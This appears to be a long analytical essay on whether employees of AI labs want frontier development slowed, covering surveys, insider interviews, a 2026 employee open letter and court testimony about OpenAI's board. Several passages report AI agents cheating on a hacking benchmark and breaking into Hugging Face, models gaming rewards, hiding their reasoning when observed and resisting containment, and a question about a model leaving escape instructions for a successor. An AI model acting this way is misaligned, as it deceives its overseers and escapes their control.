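Small differences in wording can matter as much as who answers. In an AI Impacts survey, researchers gave even odds that by 2042 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. For a question about when it would be possible to automate every occupation, the date for even odds was 2098. The two events sound nearly the same, and AI Impacts says it is unclear why the answers are 56 years apart. A question about "slowing" AI could be just as sensitive, since a respondent may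 picture anything from a few weeks of extra testing to an international ban.

Between October 1 and 9, 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had published or contributed to work on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that almost 40 percent wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This is probably the same poll, which would mean that more than a tenth of respondents chose stopping. With such a small sample, the 40 percent figure would have a margin of error of more than nine points even if Cybernews had picked the respondents at random. The respondents were also researchers in general rather than lab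 staff.

### What one reply in ten can show

A larger sample doesn't solve the problem of a low response rate. Suppose a pollster emails all 5,300 people who worked at Anthropic at the end of September 2026 to ask whether AI development should slow. One in ten, or 530 people, reply, and 212 of them (40 percent) say yes.

The 530 respondents chose to answer, so they can't be treated as a random sample, which would have a margin of error of about four points and put support between 36 and 44 percent. Nobody knows what the other 4,770 think. Based on the replies alone, support among all 5,300 could be anywhere from 4 percent (212 people), if all the non-respondents oppose slowing, to 94 percent (4,982 people), if they all favour it.

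Let *r* be the share of employees who answer a survey, *a* the share of respondents who favour slowing development, and *s* the share of non-respondents who do. Support across the company is then *ra* + (1 − *r*)*s*. If 10 percent of employees answer and 40 percent of them favour slowing, this equals 0.04 + 0.9*s*. Total support would be 22 percent if a fifth of non-respondents favoured slowing, and 49 percent if half did. A majority of the company would favour slowing only if more than 51 percent of non-respondents did.

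The gap between the lowest and highest possible values is always 1 − *r*, where *r* is the response rate. At a 10 percent response rate, the gap is 90 points whether the pollster emails one company or ten. If 80 percent of staff replied and 40 percent of those favoured slowing, the range would shrink to between 32 and 52 percent. A lab could get a response rate that high more easily than an outsider because it has a complete staff list and can send reminders, though staff would have to trust it with their answers. No lab appears to have published such a survey.

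The same arithmetic applied to the AI Impacts question on pace gives a range from about 3 to 93 percent for the share of invited researchers who preferred a slower pace. Both extremes are implausible, but narrowing the range requires evidence that people who answered resemble people who didn't. AI Impacts has looked for such evidence, and in the journal article on the 2023 round, Korzekwa of AI Impacts and his co-authors report that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. The survey's leader argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that critics underrate the survey's methods, perhaps partly because the write-up of the 2022 round was too terse.

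The check reduces concern about bias from visible differences between researchers, but it can't show whether, within each group, worried researchers were more likely to answer than unworried ones, because nobody recorded the opinions of those who didn't respond. This bias is probably limited, since the invitation went to a list of authors rather than to people known to be interested in AI risk.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience before a Harvard event on AI existential risk, using a question adapted from the 2023 AI Impacts survey. The audience's mean estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent among the AI researchers in the earlier survey. Much of the difference is probably because the audience had chosen to spend time on the topic. The slightly altered question,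 the broad answer bands, and the two years of AI progress between the surveys may explain the rest. A poll of lab staff that relied on volunteers would risk a similar distortion.

### Palisade's interviews

Palisade Research filmed 22 interviews with people who work or used to work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic for a series called *From Inside*, and had published 12 of them by October 1, 2026. Several of the arguments in the previous section come from Palisade's interviews.

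Palisade acknowledges that its sample isn't representative. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade approached people through its own contacts, those who agreed were mostly people with something to say, and members of safety teams are overrepresented. Palisade also says it broadly agrees with Jacob Coxon's accusation against the labs, and its founder, Jeffrey Ladish, is the only person in the published interviews who has worked at Anthropic. This doesn't make the speakers less sincere, but a viewer can't use 12 such interviews to estimate opinion among the roughly 10,000 people at OpenAI and Anthropic alone.

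The most quoted estimate comes from Geoffrey Irving, who compares the chance of human extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda's figure of at least 10 percent sounds moderate by comparison, but he calls it "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post. It is close to the median among researchers in the AI Impacts survey, although the survey's question also covered disempowerment, so Nanda is less of an outlier in his field than the press coverage suggests. Irving is further from the median, since only about a quarter of the researchers gave 25 percent or more.

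Neither man's widely quoted figure has a time frame, which makes it hard to compare with estimates that do. For example, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) attributes an estimate of more than 10 percent within a decade to Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment.

Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe of OpenAI is less concerned with putting a number on the risk than with the labs going ahead without knowing what it is. He describes them as racing blindfolded and says it is guesswork whether the race ends with a cure for cancer, with everyone losing their jobs or with everyone dead, according to *Uzmanlardan korkutan uyarı*, the Turkish newspaper Yeni Akit's version of the Reuters report on the interviews. His objection would stand even if the true risk turned out to be small.

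The speakers have made different choices about their own jobs. Nanda stays at DeepMind to reduce the risk, while Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight. Rosie Campbell, who left OpenAI in 2024, says the company was becoming more closed and its direction harder to influence from within, and that constant reorganisations had made matters worse. Her account fits Hirschman's idea of exit and voice, since she left after finding that speaking up achieved less.

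Mary Phuong of DeepMind made her remark about being suspicious of paid staff in response to a common objection, that talk of extinction is marketing. Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* explains the reasoning behind the objection, which is that a product powerful enough to destroy the world must be worth buying. Phuong is right that her salary gives viewers a reason for caution. The objection is weaker against former employees such as Campbell, though they may still own shares. It also doesn't fit well with statements like Uribe's, since few customers would be drawn to a company whose engineer says it doesn't know where it is going.

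Unlike a survey, the twelve interviews can show that current employees will say on camera, under their own names, that their employer's product might kill everyone. They also record the reasons in the speakers' own words. Punto Informatico points out that the speakers offer no shared solution, even though Palisade looked for people worried about the same danger.

### Worry about extinction and support for a pause

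Polls usually find that more people fear the danger of AI than want its development to stop. Public First surveyed about 2,100 American adults for Politico between September 13 and 15, 2026. According to a summary in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, titled *Politico*, 63 percent saw a real risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 48 percent wanted a pause in the development of advanced AI. At least 15 percent of respondents therefore saw the risk but did not say they wanted a pause.

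The AI Impacts results have a similar gap. Fifty-one percent of researchers put the chance of extinction or lasting disempowerment at 10 percent or more, but only 34 percent preferred a slower pace. If the two questions went to comparable groups, at least 17 percent gave a risk that high without preferring a slower pace. In the Cybernews poll, about 64 percent of respondents found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Since 48.5 percent expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, at least one in ten must have held both views.

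Researchers can give the same answer to a survey question about extinction risk and still reasonably disagree about a pause. They are asked for one probability, but the choice between pausing and continuing depends on the difference between two: the chance of disaster if training continues and the chance if it pauses. Suppose two researchers both put the risk at 10 percent if training continues. The first thinks a pause would give safety work time to catch up and cut the risk to 4 percent. The second thinks a pause would let a more careless developer take the lead and raise the risk to 12 percent. Only the first has a reason to pause. A third researcher, who puts the risk at 2 percent if training continues, may still want a pause if it would halve that risk and the drawbacks were acceptable.

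Many senior people at the labs seem to reason like the second researcher. Daniel Kokotajlo says in Palisade's series that they see themselves as the good side and believe that stopping would make things worse. Down To Earth's *‘We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans’* lists two more reasons to continue, the expected benefits and the need to build systems in order to make them safe. A person who accepts any of these reasons can sincerely report a high risk and keep working at a lab.

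Someone who mainly fears misuse may prefer to restrict who can use a dangerous model rather than pause development. Most researchers in the Cybernews poll saw the major risks in how people might use AI and in its wider effects on society. In the AI Impacts survey, 83 percent were substantially or extremely concerned that AI makes false information easier to spread, compared with 46 percent for a powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, cited by Portfolio, only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern.

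A few people in the industry may not regard the end of humanity as the worst outcome. Qureshi introduces an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun, who has held off-the-record conversations with AI researchers in Silicon Valley. One man told Sun that superintelligent AIs were more deserving than people, and that preserving their future mattered more. Sun doesn't think this view is common inside the labs, but she says it makes safety policy very hard to advance. A researcher who held it could think extinction was likely and still see little reason to stop development.

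People can also support a pause without much fear of extinction. They might want one to protect jobs, to let courts and regulators catch up, or because nobody asked the public. To learn what lab staff want, a survey would have to ask separately about stopping training, withholding release, pacing with rivals and preparing for a later slowdown, and specify whether their company would be acting alone.

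## The 2026 open letter by employees of AI companies

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of competing AI companies published a statement about the speed of their own work. The signatories far outnumbered the lab staff the interviewers had reached, and about three quarters of them gave their names. Bloomberg had already reported that a letter was circulating, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported it, according to *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, a Reuters report in The Business Times.

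### What the signers asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a very short letter, starts from the leading companies' belief that they could be close to automating AI research. The signers write that it is hard to predict how much this would speed up progress, but that there is a real risk that capabilities will advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. Society may then need "the option to buy time". They argue that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not yet exist.

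The signers therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They don't say what the tools should be, when anyone should use them or who would decide. In his commentary on the letter, Mowshowitz cites Tim Fist, a policy researcher, who observed that the letter doesn't specify the interventions or give lawmakers conclusive evidence of the risk. Fist would start by building the government's capacity to monitor the labs and by enforcing export controls on chips. Lauren Deason, a signer who works on evaluations at Meta, commented that people will need much more clarity about what the ability to pace development means.

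The request opens by mentioning "work already underway to monitor frontier model releases". Mowshowitz takes this as a pitch to the White House that ties the new effort to existing policy. In the two months before the letter, the Trump administration had restricted several new models. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. Those measures limited who could use finished models, while the signers are concerned with the development of new ones.

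The statement does not ask any company to slow down now, as Nolan (2026) noted in Fortune's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. All the signers agreed that a slowdown should be possible, and many of them hope never to need one. Some of the press misreported the request. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story on ABC7, said that top staff had urged the US government to slow AI development so that safety measures could catch up.

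Some signers want development to slow, and said so in their public comments. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the signers he had talked to "don't want a pause", and he may well be right about them.

### How many signed

The letter had 1,134 signatures, some of them anonymous, on launch day. The count reached 1,171 and then 1,224 the next day. Around July 30, Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* put the total at more than 1,290, and by August 2 the programmer Simon Willison was reporting 1,324. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who signed, gave a figure of about 1,337 in his newsletter.

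A GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), saved the whole list and its comments on launch day. In that copy, 533 signers work at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The remaining 18 work at other companies, including Thinking Machines, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Mowshowitz found xAI, now part of SpaceX, conspicuously missing.

Anthropic therefore supplied nearly half the signatures with a much smaller workforce than Google's or Meta's. That evening Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, divided slightly higher signature counts by each company's LinkedIn headcount, and Mowshowitz reprinted the results. LinkedIn's headcounts are rough: its July figure for Anthropic was higher than the one the company reported for the end of September, and its figure for OpenAI was more than twice the one in The Information's organisation chart for the same month. The table shows how the shares change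 with the other headcounts.

| Company | Signers, evening of July 28 | LinkedIn headcount | Share | Other headcount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | 5,300 | 10.3% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | about 4,500 | 7.8% |
| Google / DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | none | none |

About one in ten Anthropic employees signed on the first day. At OpenAI, at least one in thirty did, and perhaps one in thirteen. The Google row is less useful because its 199 signers and its headcount seem to cover different groups. Mowshowitz reads the headcount as DeepMind's, but the signers include people from elsewhere in Google, such as a security chief at Google Cloud. Meta had 62 signers, but their share means little without a headcount for its AI staff.

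These shares are the minimum support for the request. Employees who didn't sign may have agreed with it but disliked petitions, worried about publicity or never heard of the letter. Mowshowitz thinks the effort focused on senior staff, so many junior employees may have learned of it late. The list grew by 190 names between July 28 and August 2, and most of those people probably already supported the request on the first day.

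A petition works like a survey that records only the people who answer yes, so *a* is 1 in the formula from the previous section. If *r* is now the share who signed and *s* is the share of non-signers who agree with the request, total support is *r* + (1 − *r*)*s*. At Anthropic, 10.3 percent signed, so support could be anywhere from 10.3 to 100 percent. It would exceed half if slightly more than 44 percent of non-signers agreed, which is plausible for such a mild request.

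The minimum holds only if anonymous signers work where they say they do. The launch-day list included 267 of them, and excluding them all would reduce the total by a little under a quarter. The minimum also measures support only for the request as written, so it does not show that a tenth of Anthropic wants to slow down now.

The signers include recruiters, sales staff, lawyers and a labour economist, as well as safety researchers and many of the people who train the models. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, commented that the models do more of the work every month and that this has significantly increased the company's rate of progress. He doesn't know where the acceleration will end, and he thinks it prudent "to have the ability to slow down deliberately".

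### How far the signers differ

Seventy people had left public comments by the end of launch day, all in a personal capacity. Only a handful call for a slowdown outright. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compares AI that builds better AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. He writes that no one is willing to stop alone, so "we must coordinate to slow down the race". David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, is afraid of every path that doesn't include a negotiated slowdown in the near future.

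Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not believe the current pace is dangerous yet, but he wants the option of deliberate pacing in case faster AI research makes it dangerous within a couple of years. Dawn Song, Meta's vice-president of AI research, goes further and calls deliberate pacing a heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure that the world may never need. She is not complacent about AI, and her evaluation work includes ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark that OpenAI's agents were trying to cheat on when they broke into Hugging Face.

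Danny Sawyer, a senior research scientist at Google, doubts that pacing would help. He expects it to be extremely difficult and thinks a careless attempt could do more harm than good. He signed because, if someone is going to try it anyway, he would rather they follow a plan researchers had worked out beforehand than react suddenly in a crisis. The signature total includes both him and Gao, who thinks survival depends on a slowdown.

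The signers also disagree about who should act. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, would like the labs to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. This is closer to Geoffrey Irving's view that companies can do much of this themselves. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic considers voluntary commitments inadequate and wants binding regulation now. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hopes that the government's tools "will not be expansive or excessive", and he isn't sure that automated research is the right target. But he adds that many frontier capabilities have both good and harmful uses, and that this may already justify pacing.

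Luke Drago of Thinking Machines raises another worry about government action, that many proposals for a pause would put control of AI into a few hands. He signed because he thinks a mechanism invented during a crisis is likely to be bad, and early work might produce one that doesn't let a single actor "own the future".

The signers disagree less about withholding release, perhaps because few of them mention it. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI warns that rules that cover only public models would push the most advanced capabilities into private systems that few people can use. Such rules, he writes, could "slow access without slowing the frontier". Anthropic similarly said in its reply to Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

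The signers mean different things by "slow". Grace Atwood of Anthropic writes that slowing down does not mean a lower pace of research and development. She wants the industry to direct more of its capabilities towards safety research. Micah Carroll, who works on preparedness for misalignment at OpenAI, means something much more drastic. He thinks the world may soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development", and that it should begin building the necessary trust now. Both could sign because the letter's request covers only preparation for a slowdown.

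Mowshowitz considers this breadth the letter's main achievement. People could support the groundwork without believing that the time for a slowdown had come or endorsing any particular account of the danger. He is right that this is why so many signed, but it also means that the number of signatures is little evidence of what any signatory would want their employer to do next month.

### Whether signing was dissent

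Many signers had little to disagree with in their employer's stated position. Anthropic said it supported the petition and noted that its chief executive and several co-founders had signed. In research published in June, it had argued, in nearly the same words as the letter, that the world lacked the tools to deliberately pace AI progress. OpenAI also endorsed the idea, posting on X that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. The day after the launch, Sam Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

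The first 20 names on the site include the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, along with five Anthropic co-founders. One of the five is Amodei, the only chief executive among the 20. Signing was therefore hardly dissent for Anthropic employees, since they were publicly agreeing with the head of their company.

The letter also differs from what Hirschman called voice, because the signers address Washington instead of their own managers. One reader of Mowshowitz's post argued that staff letters work when they put pressure on management, as when OpenAI employees demanded Altman's return in 2023. This reader doubted that employees could change the policy of a government reluctant to give international bodies control over important decisions. Another reader, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, found such letters very useful. This reader wrote that officials know they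 can't tell which issues matter, so a credible public signal helps them justify acting.

Some signers still clearly disagreed with their employers. Swante Scholz, who works at Google, worries that the company is contributing to a race that makes catastrophe much more likely. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, described the industry's goal of building things smarter than humans, when nobody knows how to keep them under control, as "an insane and suicidal thing to do". Anthropic has not endorsed that statement. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding product, had asked the major labs in June to consider a coordinated pause, a larger request than the one he signed in July.

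It is less clear why 267 people stayed anonymous. Some may have feared their employers, particularly at companies that had not endorsed the letter, while others may have wanted to avoid attention from strangers or the press. The proportion of anonymous signers was higher in the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter about employees' freedom to criticise AI companies, at six of 13, according to The Hill.

Two of the named signers, Jacob Coxon of Anthropic and Sofia Liguori of Google DeepMind, later resigned in protest. Liguori left over military contracts. Her signature shows that a person can object mainly to present uses of AI and still want the world to be able to slow its development, but it isn't evidence that she wanted training to stop.

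On balance, the letter is better evidence of agreement between staff and management than of conflict. It does show that worry about automated research extends well beyond the safety teams, to include the people who set research priorities. Staff support for a request that OpenAI or Anthropic had already refused would be a better test of dissent.

### Objections and replies

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants the race to superintelligence to stop, says the letter is too soft. The signers begin by saying that AI could help create a dramatically better future, but that this is not guaranteed. Soares compares them to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge is merely dangerous or almost certain to collapse, but issue a joint statement about better commutes. The authorities would close such a bridge at once. He would have written that society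 may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

Mowshowitz prefers Soares's sentence but thinks the word "stop" would have lost many signatures. Comments by at least one signer support this view. An OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy called this the first letter of its kind to seem meaningfully reasonable, and told followers that signing did not mean favouring a stop. Soares was glad the statement existed and thankful for the work behind it. His complaint about candour is fair, because a reader could finish the letter without learning that some signers fear for human survival.

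Some critics object that Chinese companies may catch up or take the lead if the United States slows down. Several signers share this concern. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wants the country to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advance. Alex Zhao, also of OpenAI, thinks American labs could coordinate fairly easily but that an arms race with China is a much larger threat. These signers want any slowdown to be international and enforceable. Dean Ball of OpenAI believes an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with, and some experts have suggested one modelled on nuclear arms control, with verification and limits on both sides.

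The United States could prepare such an agreement without losing any of its lead, so the objection doesn't defeat the request. The objection is stronger against the hope that anyone could use the tools. When Amodei made his stronger proposal in September, Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Chinese newspaper Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI development. Both reactions were to Amodei's essay, which came weeks after the letter, but they came from the two countries whose cooperation the signers need.

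Other critics suspect self-interest, because today's leading companies could shape the rules for pacing to keep smaller rivals behind. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his signature a conflicted endorsement for this reason. He firmly opposes regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its advantage, but he thinks governments need to understand what is coming. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that agreement among such bitter rivals is a warning people should take seriously. That is a weak reply to the charge of capture, since rivals can all gain from rules that keep newcomers out. The charge is hard to settle because the letter is vague. Whether the tools would favour the leading companies depends on a design that nobody has yet proposed.

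The timing gave more reason for suspicion. The Next Web pointed out that the same labs had championed openness only days earlier, though Willison notes that Anthropic did not sign the industry's letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For the other labs, there is a tension between supporting open weights and pacing development, but not a contradiction. A government can't easily control how people use a model once its weights are public, so tools for pacing would have to work earlier, while a company is still training it.

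The last common charge is that talk of danger is advertising. Alberto says Amodei's September essay could be read as a marketing ploy ahead of Anthropic's share sale, though he chooses to take it at face value. The suspicion fits the companies' endorsements better than the individual signatures. Endorsing future tools required almost nothing of OpenAI and Anthropic and made them look responsible. Anonymous signers gained no personal attention, and a manager who calls the industry's goal suicidal does not promote the company well. One anonymous commenter from Anthropic writes that politicians often seem to think the capabilities might be marketing. This person says the debate inside the companies is whether AI will be advancing itself beyond human control "in two years or four".

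### The calls to stop in 2023 and 2025

Two earlier public statements called for much more. According to *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), an open letter in March 2023 urged all AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to develop shared safety protocols. The signatories included some DeepMind researchers and Elon Musk, who launched xAI a few months later. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 letter, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost everything. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that such systems could be safe and controllable, and strong public support for building them.

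The public could sign both statements, whereas *Pacing the Frontier* was for employees of AI companies, so comparing the totals would not show whether lab staff have become more or less willing to object. The demands also differ. Amodei, who signed in 2026, still thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense. Lab researchers who signed the 2023 letter were asking their employers to postpone their next large training runs for at least six months, when the leading companies had no intention of doing so. A researcher could sign the 2026 letter and still start a larger training run, so a lab researcher's signature on the 2023 letter is stronger evidence of dissent.

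## What is said inside the companies: anonymous accounts and court records

More than a thousand employees of AI companies signed the 2026 open letter. Four months later, Mills published an account, based on unnamed sources, of what staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were saying in private. The best sworn evidence of private disagreement comes from a lawsuit against OpenAI, in which former executives and directors described how the board came to remove Sam Altman in November 2023.

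### The Axios report of November 2026

Mills's article appeared on Axios on November 24 and drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They told her that both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release such models safely. They also said that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers, and that in internal tests the models had become difficult or even impossible to contain or control.

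The sources had two technical worries, that the models cheat to earn their rewards and that they hide their reasoning. Each problem makes the other worse, because a model that cheats more and reveals less can finish a test with a high score and no evidence of cheating.

One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", and that many of today's methods would then stop working. This prediction about future models is separate from most of the article's claims, which concern models that already exist.

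Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others thought the companies should stop training new models entirely. A middle proposal was to keep the most capable models inside the companies and give outsiders access only through products for business, science or mathematics. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, a summary of the Axios report, adds the researchers' warning that internal testing and use carry risks too. A company that restricted access this way would also still want to train the next model, because a better one would improve its products.

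Some employees also feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Executives at both companies had publicly warned about the same dangers, but an executive can believe those warnings and still approve a launch that worries the staff, so the complaint may be more about decisions than beliefs. Mills gives no example of an executive overruling a safety objection, which would have made the complaint much easier to judge.

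Neither company disputed the account in its reply. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. That does not address the employees who want training to stop. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company's responsibility "starts in training" and that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost. Six days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had put off pretraining its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

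### What the report leaves open

Mills doesn't say how many people hold each view, which company they work for or what jobs they do. Some of her sources on whether to train new models work outside both companies. Anthropic and OpenAI together employ about 10,000 people, so even if every source worked at one of them, she would have heard from roughly one employee in 400. If only 1 percent of staff wanted training to stop, that would still be about 100 people, or four times her number of sources. She could therefore have written the same article whether almost all staff wanted to continue or half wanted to stop.

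The sources' jobs matter as much as their number, because an engineer who ran a containment test knows what happened in it, while a colleague in sales may have heard about it secondhand. Mills attributes the fears about profits to people with direct knowledge of what releasing the models would mean, but she doesn't make clear who witnessed the tests.

The article also leaves unclear what the models did. It describes none of the internal tests in which control failed and gives no figures for how often a model hid its reasoning. Its concrete example of dangerous behaviour is the Hugging Face break-in, which outside investigators had already examined. The claim about hidden reasoning has some independent support, since testers had found that OpenAI's Astra wrote down less once it learned that someone was reading.

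Mills gives more detail about the models' abilities. A mathematician at Anthropic, helped by an unreleased Claude model, presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproven for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped prove results for hundreds of other problems. These examples support the claim that the internal models are far ahead of the public ones, but mathematical ability alone does not show that a model is hard to control.

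Daily Sabah and Business Today later retold the Axios report without new sources from inside the companies. Business Today's headline put "Stop training new models" in quotation marks, although in the original these words are Mills's paraphrase of what some insiders want. Anyone who saw only that headline would think employees had made a joint demand, but the article describes a disagreement.

IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* includes a separate account from the AI commentator Andrew Curran, who wrote that attitudes among people he knew at the labs had begun to shift in June because models had become more persistent and more capable in internal tests. If he is right, those tests had begun to worry staff before the July break-in. But his acquaintances may be no more typical than Mills's sources. Jacob Coxon has described talk inside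 Anthropic under his own name, though he did so as he resigned in protest.

### The reaction in Congress

Democrats in Congress treated the report as a reason to question the companies. Representative Greg Casar of Texas wrote that the public deserved "to hear directly from these employees", and Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it "absolutely indefensible" to put off action until the following year, according to IBTimes UK.

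Casar had been asking for testimony since the summer. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that House Democrats wanted AI chief executives to testify under oath, which only the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, could arrange. One of their written questions to OpenAI was whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints.

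Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas themselves from January 3, 2027, when they take control of both chambers. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the technology inquiries that lawmakers say they plan to pursue. Its entries for the week after the Axios report concern Nvidia, Google and Department of Homeland Security contractors. The employees' warnings evidently had to compete for attention, above all with a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and the company's chip exports to China.

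New laws may take longer than hearings. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), they will be hard to pass because legislation moves slowly and Donald Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that wants compulsory audits of frontier developers, told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. Such audits would let outsiders check claims like those of Mills's sources without relying on leaks.

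### The complaints about Sam Altman before November 2023

One of the earliest recorded disputes at OpenAI concerned a promise to stop competing. The company's 2018 charter said that if a careful rival came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most work at least as well as people, OpenAI would stop competing with the rival and help it. Staff called this the merge-and-assist clause. When OpenAI was negotiating a deal with Microsoft in 2019, Dario Amodei, then a research leader at OpenAI, put the clause at the top of a ranked list of safety demands. Altman agreed to protect it.

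Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes The New Yorker's account of what followed. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that allowed Microsoft to block any merger by OpenAI. Altman denied that the provision existed, even after Amodei read it aloud, and Amodei had to get another colleague to confirm it to Altman. Altman says he doesn't remember this. The story depends heavily on Amodei, who left in 2020 and now runs a rival company, but the text of the contract could show whether the provision existed.

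The complaints continued after Amodei left. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, criticised Altman's leadership style in a 2022 memo that mentioned "constant panic", according to Invezz's *Verdict delivered, cracks exposed* (2026). Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a board member, spent at least a year considering whether to try to remove Altman. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports his testimony that he had collected evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of Altman setting executives against one another.

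The resulting document ran to 52 pages. In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever said the independent directors had asked him to prepare it. He sent it only to them, in a form that would disappear, because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away. He believed the board should dismiss Altman, which it did in November 2023.

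The role of safety in Altman's removal is easy to overstate. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted for it, testified that there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern involving Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to board oversight (Fortune, 2026). Sutskever connected the complaint more directly to AI, calling Altman's conduct "not conducive to safe AGI", according to Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown*. Fortune (2025), citing reporting by the journalist Karen Hao, says Murati had also told staff in 2023 that she wasn't comfortable with Altman leading them to AGI.

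OpenAI had a deployment safety board, an internal group that reviewed models before release. Murati testified on video that Altman had told her the legal department considered a review unnecessary for a new model, according to a Reuters report quoted by Lenz, a site that checks claims. Asked whether he was telling the truth, Murati said "No". She had found that Altman's account did not match that of Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer.

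Sutskever's document seems to cover the same episode, but he was a weaker witness. He had taken most of his screenshots from Murati and had not spoken to Kwon or to others named in the document. He said under oath that he did not know whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the review. At the time he thought he knew Altman's position on the question, but later realised his knowledge was secondhand. The experience taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

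Safety was part of the case against Altman, mainly because the directors could not supervise a company whose chief executive they did not trust to keep them informed. Sutskever wanted a different chief executive, and the reported testimony includes no request from him or Murati to slow or stop training. Both later founded AI companies. Their example suggests that not every safety complaint at a lab implies support for a pause.

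### The staff letter demanding his return

After the board fired Altman, about 95 percent of OpenAI's staff signed a letter calling on the directors to resign and bring him back, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. The signers threatened to accept jobs that Microsoft had offered them. Altman was back within a week.

In Hirschman's terms, the staff backed voice with a credible threat of exit, and it worked quickly. They were supporting a chief executive whom several of the company's most safety-minded people distrusted. A board that tried to halt training against its staff's wishes could face the same threat if a rival was ready to hire them and continue the work.

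Many people signed the letter, but their reasons are less certain. Sutskever signed it days after voting to remove Altman. He recalled executives telling the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied, in effect, that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he did not think these qualified. His signature suggests that some people signed to save the company, whatever they thought of Altman's honesty. Others may have signed to protect their shares or to avoid being among the few who refused.

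Sutskever testified that, on the weekend after the dismissal, the directors also discussed a proposal for OpenAI to merge with Anthropic, under which Anthropic's leaders would run OpenAI. He was very unhappy about the idea and recalled that the other directors were much more supportive. Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks soon ended. A merger would have been close to what OpenAI had promised in the merge-and-assist clause, although Sutskever did not suggest that the directors were invoking it.

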